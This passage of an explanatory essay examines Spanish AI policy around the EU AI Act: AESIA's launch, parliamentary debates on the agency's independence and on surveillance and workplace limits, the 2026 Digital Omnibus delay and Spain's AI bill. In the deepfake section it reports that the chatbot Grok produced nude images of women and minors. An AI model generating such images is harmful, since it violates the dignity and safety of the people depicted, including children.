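The ministry's press note quotes Escrivá at greater length from the same press conference, promising the highest standards of sustainability and ethics and a technology that serves the well-being of all citizens. This quotation is more polished and more general than his remark about machines, and is less useful as evidence of what he thought.

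### Global standards at Santa Fe

At the end of May, Escrivá closed the debate on AI at the annual Spain–United States Forum in Santa Fe, New Mexico. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation reported that he presented the AI Act and the new Spanish strategy as examples of good practice for transparent, open AI centred on people's rights.

Escrivá wanted countries to agree on minimum standards for AI through bodies such as the OECD, UNESCO and the G20. The ministry said the aim was to avoid "fragmented approaches and regulatory gaps". When rules differ, companies have to adapt the same product to each country, and where no rule applies, they can develop or sell systems that put the public at risk. Common standards would help with both problems, which fit the argument that regulation and innovation could support each other.

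Countries can go further than a minimum standard, so this is consistent with the January speech, in which Escrivá expected them to set some limits of their own. The harder problem was getting other governments to accept the standard. He was recommending the European model in the United States, which had no comparable federal law, and the ministry's note does not mention any American response.

According to the note, Escrivá and Ledo, Artigas's successor, met executives from Cisco, Intel, Google, Microsoft and Amazon during the rest of the trip to discuss responsible AI, chips and data centres, among other things. In his speech he had also told countries to prepare for AI in four areas that all involve building capacity, namely supercomputing, data centres, language models and talent.

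### The launch of AESIA

On 19 June 2024 Escrivá and Ledo presented AESIA in A Coruña. Ignasi Belda had just become the agency's director general, and the agency had just obtained the right to use the La Terraza building as its headquarters. Belda was in Brussels that day for a meeting of the AI Board, where the member states coordinate how they apply the Act.

The launch shows how hard it can be to separate Escrivá's words from his ministry's. The headline of the government's report, La Moncloa's *Escrivá* (2024), quotes him as saying that AESIA is "a pioneer in Europe" and that its functions are key to a reliable and ethical AI. The same sentence is the title of a slide from the event, so it was written beforehand, although he may well have read it out.

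In the launch slides from La Moncloa, the government described the Act as seeking a balance between technological innovation and respect for rights and values, which is close to the "delicate balance" Artigas had spoken of in December. The slides for Escrivá's January speech also mentioned balance, but between the benefits of AI and the uncertainties of using it, with no mention of rights. The closest recorded remark by Escrivá himself is the one he made at AMETIC about regulating without harming innovation.

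The government gave AESIA five tasks. First, as a "think and do tank", it would study trends and risks, publish guides for the public and help build a social consensus on the limits of AI decision-making. Second, it would supervise high-risk systems under the Act, coordinate with sector authorities and act as Spain's single point of contact with Europe. Third, it would work with the European AI Office and other countries' supervisors so that the rules were interpreted the same way everywhere. Fourth, it would promote innovation, partly through the test environments, or sandboxes, mentioned in its statute. Fifth, it would represent Spain in international debates on AI.

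Escrivá had told the committee in January that the agency should build up its ability to analyse AI before supervising it. The slides follow much the same order. The agency's next steps were to hire specialists, set up the sandbox and evaluate the ALIA models to develop good practice. The general work had to be ready by 2026 and the work on particular sectors by 2027.

In January, Escrivá wanted to organise a debate with Parliament to reach a consensus on limits. In June, the plan was for the agency to lead the debate with civil society, AI developers, unions and employers, academics and small companies, and the slides do not mention Parliament. An agency can't make law, so Parliament would still have to act if the participants wanted a new limit.

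Local newspapers emphasized different parts of the message the next day, according to the headlines in Universidade da Coruña's *Dossier prensa escrita e dixital CEDI* (2024). La Opinión de La Coruña wrote that AESIA would be Spain's "voice" in Europe on the risks and limits of AI. El Ideal Gallego and Diario de Bergantiños led with Escrivá's assurance that state investment would attract young talent to Galicia's main technology hub.

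## Where critics disagreed and what happened later

Escrivá first faced critics on the afternoon of his speech, 29 January 2024, in a committee session that lasted three and a half hours. Most of the seven party spokespeople wanted to talk about broadband, microchips or the powers of the regions, but two raised objections that concern the AI Act. Cortés Carballo, of the conservative People's Party, objected to AESIA's dependence on the government. Andala Ubbi, of Sumar, the left-wing junior coalition partner, wanted stronger protection against biometric surveillance and monitoring at work. Nobody complained that the Act would burden companies, although that objection later did more to change the law than either of theirs.

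### Whether AESIA had to be independent

Cortés said that the agency in A Coruña was still undeveloped, which was true, since it did not begin work until June. He then reminded Escrivá that the European "directive" called for an independent body, whereas the minister himself chose AESIA's director general. (The Act is a regulation, but the slip does not affect his argument.)

Escrivá replied that the agency "does not have to be independent" and told Cortés to check the European text, according to the transcript from the Congreso de los Diputados. He softened this almost immediately, saying that the agency did not need to be completely independent and that the question was open to debate. As the former head of an independent authority, he had some sympathy for the idea, but he insisted that the Act did not require it. Cortés did not return to the matter in his second speech.

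The main rule is in the European Commission's text of *Article 70* of the Act, which says national authorities must "exercise their powers independently, impartially and without bias" and their members must avoid anything incompatible with their duties. The article does not regulate who appoints an authority's director or how long the director serves, and it does not stop a country from attaching the authority to a ministry.

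An authority can act independently without having independent status. Suppose AESIA investigates the company that makes the hiring program, and the minister calls the director to ask for leniency. Article 70 requires the director to refuse. A fixed term and protection from dismissal would make refusing much easier, but Article 70 does not require them. Escrivá read the law correctly on this point, but his first answer was too broad, because an authority that took orders from the minister on individual cases would break the law.

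The Act is stricter about AI in policing, migration and the courts. Article 74(8) of *Reglamento (UE) 2024/1689* (Parlamento Europeo y Consejo de la Unión Europea, 2024), the Act's official Spanish text, requires each country to assign supervision of these high-risk systems to its data protection authority or to another body that meets the same conditions, including complete independence. Escrivá's answer therefore works for hiring software but not for police use of facial recognition.

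Cortés also had a practical point, because Escrivá's ministry was promoting AI with subsidies and investment funds and wanted civil servants to use AI tools. AESIA might one day have to fine a company that the ministry had financed, or examine a tool that the ministry itself used, since public authorities also have duties under the Act. Earlier in the same reply, Escrivá had told Cortés that independent evaluators should judge the government's policies, so that the verdict would not depend on an argument between the two of them. That reasoning would seem to apply to the ministry's own AI tools too. Cortés gave no example of interference, but the agency had no cases yet in which it could have occurred.

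Escrivá had also said that it remained to be seen how other countries would organise their supervision. By May 2025, according to Clyde & Co's *Preparing for enforcement* (2025), some were setting up new central authorities, while others were giving the work to existing ones, such as their data protection authorities.

### Stronger rules on cameras and at work

Andala Ubbi, a computer engineer, welcomed the Act as a great advance led by Spain. But she thought it might not be firm enough on biometric surveillance and monitoring at work, and she wanted the ministry and AESIA to lead a Spanish law with stronger safeguards. She spoke of transposing the Act, although it is a regulation and applies directly.

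Escrivá answered that a regulation needs no transposition and that AESIA would assess the high-risk uses once it had a legal framework. He did not discuss either of her examples. When he returned to her questions, he said he had already dealt with risky uses. In her second speech she moved on to other subjects, such as public data for software developers and the shortage of women in the sector.

He was right about transposition, as the Spanish law firm Garrigues confirms. But a regulation can allow countries to go further than its own rules, and the AI Act does so for both subjects that Andala Ubbi had named.

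Article 2(11) lets member states keep or introduce laws on employers' use of AI that are "more favourable to workers", and encourage collective agreements to the same effect (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*). If the supermarket chain bought a second program to time its cashiers and recommend whom to dismiss, it would be a "deployer", the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system. CDT Europe's *EU AI Act Explainer* (2025) notes that this would be so even if the chain had built the program itself. The Act permits such a program if it meets the high-risk duties, but Spain could forbid dismissals based on it or make the chain negotiate its use with the unions.

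It is less clear whether Article 2(11) covers the program that ranks applicants, because applicants do not work for the chain yet. Critics of either program can still rely on ordinary labour law, which Recital 9 of the Act leaves untouched "insofar as" it is not specific to AI. A new Spanish law about AI at work would have to rely on Article 2(11).

Cristofolini (2024), writing in an Italian labour law journal, reached a conclusion close to Andala Ubbi's. She found the Act better than its earlier drafts but still ambiguous in places, and treated it as a minimum that governments, unions and employers could build on.

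Member states have even more discretion over biometric surveillance. Under Article 5(5), the exceptions to the ban on real-time identification by the police apply only in countries that pass a law to allow them. Spain could adopt all, some or none of the exceptions, and it could attach stricter conditions.

Searches of stored video are a better reason for concern. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch points out that the Act does not ban them, and that suspicion of any crime is enough to justify one. The announcement in December 2023 had limited them to serious crimes. Here too, Article 26(10) lets a country set stricter limits. The Act does not cover AI that a government uses exclusively for national security, so only other laws can restrict it.

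Spain has the least choice in Escrivá's own example, the assessment of high-risk uses. Annex III of the Act sets the same eight sensitive areas for every country. The exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, one of the steps in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025), is also the same everywhere. Under Article 6, a program that only converts CVs into a common format might qualify for the exemption, but one that profiles applicants to rank them cannot. The supplier first assesses whether its system qualifies, and AESIA can challenge that assessment, but both have to apply the European test.

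Escrivá corrected Andala Ubbi on the legal form but did not answer her on the substance. He had opened the session by asking Parliament to help him decide the limits of AI, and she had proposed two initial limits.

### Whether the Act holds companies back

France, Germany and Italy had worried in 2023 that binding rules would hold back European developers, and critics continued to make this complaint after the negotiations ended. It is most convincing for small companies. If testing and documenting the hiring program costs €100,000, a company with 20 customers has to recover €5,000 from each, while a competitor with 2,000 customers needs only €50 from each. A law meant to apply equally to everyone could therefore favour the large companies, many of them American, that European start-ups are trying to catch up with.

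Timing was also a problem for companies, because most of the Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, before the key technical standards were ready. The Act describes these duties in general terms, and the standards are meant to turn them into requirements an engineer can check. Without the standards, the small company would have known that it had to look for bias in its data, but not how much testing would satisfy AESIA.

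The European Commission, which had proposed the Act, accepted part of this criticism. During 2025 it held a public consultation, ran a "reality check" in which companies and others described their experience, and consulted a panel of small and medium-sized businesses. When it presented its amendments, it wrote that the consultations had "revealed implementation challenges". This is good evidence that the Act was hard to apply, but not that the high-risk duties had reduced innovation, because those duties had not started. Some companies may have dropped products in anticipation, but nobody could yet compare the real costs with the benefits.

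In the Act's defence, one law for 27 countries should cost a company less than 27 different laws. If every government wrote its own rules for hiring software, a company in Valencia would need to adapt its program before selling it in Lyon. Escrivá's May 2024 argument that people accept AI more readily when they know its limits also supports the Act. The company would still have to pay the €100,000, but a single law and greater public acceptance could both bring it more customers over whom to spread the cost.

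His successor, Óscar López, went further in May 2026, saying that Spain was "the best example" that regulation and innovation do not compete. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (2026) quotes him and reports that he cited studies by Stanford University and Microsoft to show that Spain was a world leader in developing, adopting and regulating AI. Even if Spain does rank high, its ranking is weak evidence of the Act's effect, because the same regulation applies in every member state and so cannot explain why Spain would do better than Italy or Poland.

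The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* says more cautiously that the Act "aims to" promote innovation while ensuring a high level of protection. No one could have claimed more for the Act when Escrivá was minister.

### The delay of 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. Most of the high-risk duties had been due to begin six days later.

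Under the new timetable, set out in Bristows' *The Digital Omnibus on AI*, most high-risk systems have until 2 December 2027 to comply. Systems that serve as safety components in products with their own EU rules have until 2 August 2028. The hiring program belongs to the first group, so applicants it ranks today cannot yet rely on the Act's duties about biased data, record-keeping and human oversight. Data protection law and the ban on discrimination still protect them.

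The Commission had wanted a more flexible delay. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other tools were available. The Parliament and the Council rejected this and chose fixed dates.

Fixed dates fit Escrivá's view that companies need certainty, but the original Act had them too, and the EU moved the most important one less than a week before it was due to apply. Companies that had prepared on time had therefore spent their money more than a year early, and competitors that had ignored the deadline lost nothing. Companies may well remember this when the next deadline approaches.

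López's ministry, not Escrivá's, shaped Spain's position on the Omnibus. *La Unión Europea acuerda la propuesta de España de prohibir los ‘deepfakes’* (2026), published by the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, describes the outcome. The Parliament wanted to move the Act's duties for products such as medical devices, toys and lifts into the existing laws on those products. Spain opposed this as deregulation that would fragment the single market. In the end only industrial machinery moved, with safeguards. Spain also supported keeping a simplified register of systems that fall in an Annex III area but that their suppliers consider harmless. Without the register, AESIA would find it harder to notice when a supplier had wrongly exempted a system.

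### The ban on sexual deepfakes

The Omnibus also made the Act stricter in one respect, by banning AI systems that make sexual deepfakes. Spain proposed the ban in January 2026, after Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had produced nude images of women and minors. France backed the proposal, the member states supported it in mid-March, and the negotiators accepted it in the early hours of 7 May. This account comes from the Spanish ministry, so it naturally puts Spain at the centre.

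The ban covers AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. It applies to companies that sell such a system and to people who use one. A separate ban covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Both bans were due to take effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*.

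Andala Ubbi had raised the problem two years before Spain made its proposal. In the January 2024 session, she mentioned Almendralejo, a town in Extremadura where AI-generated nude images of local schoolgirls had circulated, and asked Escrivá whether he had plans to protect minors. He was answering dozens of questions and did not answer this one. The original Act, which he had just presented as a Spanish success, required creators to label deepfakes but did not ban tools for making sexual ones.

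### Spain's AI bill and AESIA's powers

Spain was the first member state to create an AI supervisor, but it was slow to give the agency the power to impose penalties. Under Spanish law, an authority can impose a fine only if a law defines the offence and the penalty, and the AI Act leaves much of this to the member states. The cabinet approved a first draft of such a law in March 2025 but did not send the bill to Congress until 26 May 2026, after the 2 August 2025 deadline for having national supervision in place.

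The bill divides supervision among several bodies. Sector authorities continue to supervise the products they already cover, such as toys, vehicles and medical devices. AESIA becomes the single point of contact for the Act and the main supervisor for AI in areas without product rules, such as employment and education. It shares supervision of those areas with the data protection agency and the General Council of the Judiciary, the governing body of Spain's judges. The highest fines match those in the Act, and fines for the lightest offences can reach €500,000 or 0.5% of turnover, with reductions for companies that pay promptly or correct the problem.

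This partly meets Cortés's objection, because two bodies outside the ministry would supervise some of the most sensitive uses. The objection still applies to hiring software, which stays with AESIA. In its press note on the bill, the ministry mentions no change to how the government appoints the agency's director.

The press note also doesn't mention new limits on police cameras or on monitoring at work, the two areas where Andala Ubbi had wanted Spain to go further. The main additions to the European rules concern the state's own use of AI. The government would have to keep an inventory of the AI systems used in administrative procedures, including those that are not high-risk, and an "AI delegate" would coordinate how public bodies apply the rules. Both measures would need a further decree. They resemble what Escrivá wanted in 2024, when he said public offices should try AI first and earn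 people's trust, but the ministry attributes them to suggestions from the public consultation.

AESIA would also run the national sandbox. The ministry had already run one before EU law required it, and called the experience satisfactory. The sandbox may be the most useful part of the bill for the small company with the hiring program, because the company could find out what the supervisor expects before it risks a fine.

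The government presented the bill as an organic law, which needs an absolute majority in Congress. The two governing parties did not have one, so they needed votes from some of the other parties that had questioned Escrivá in 2024.
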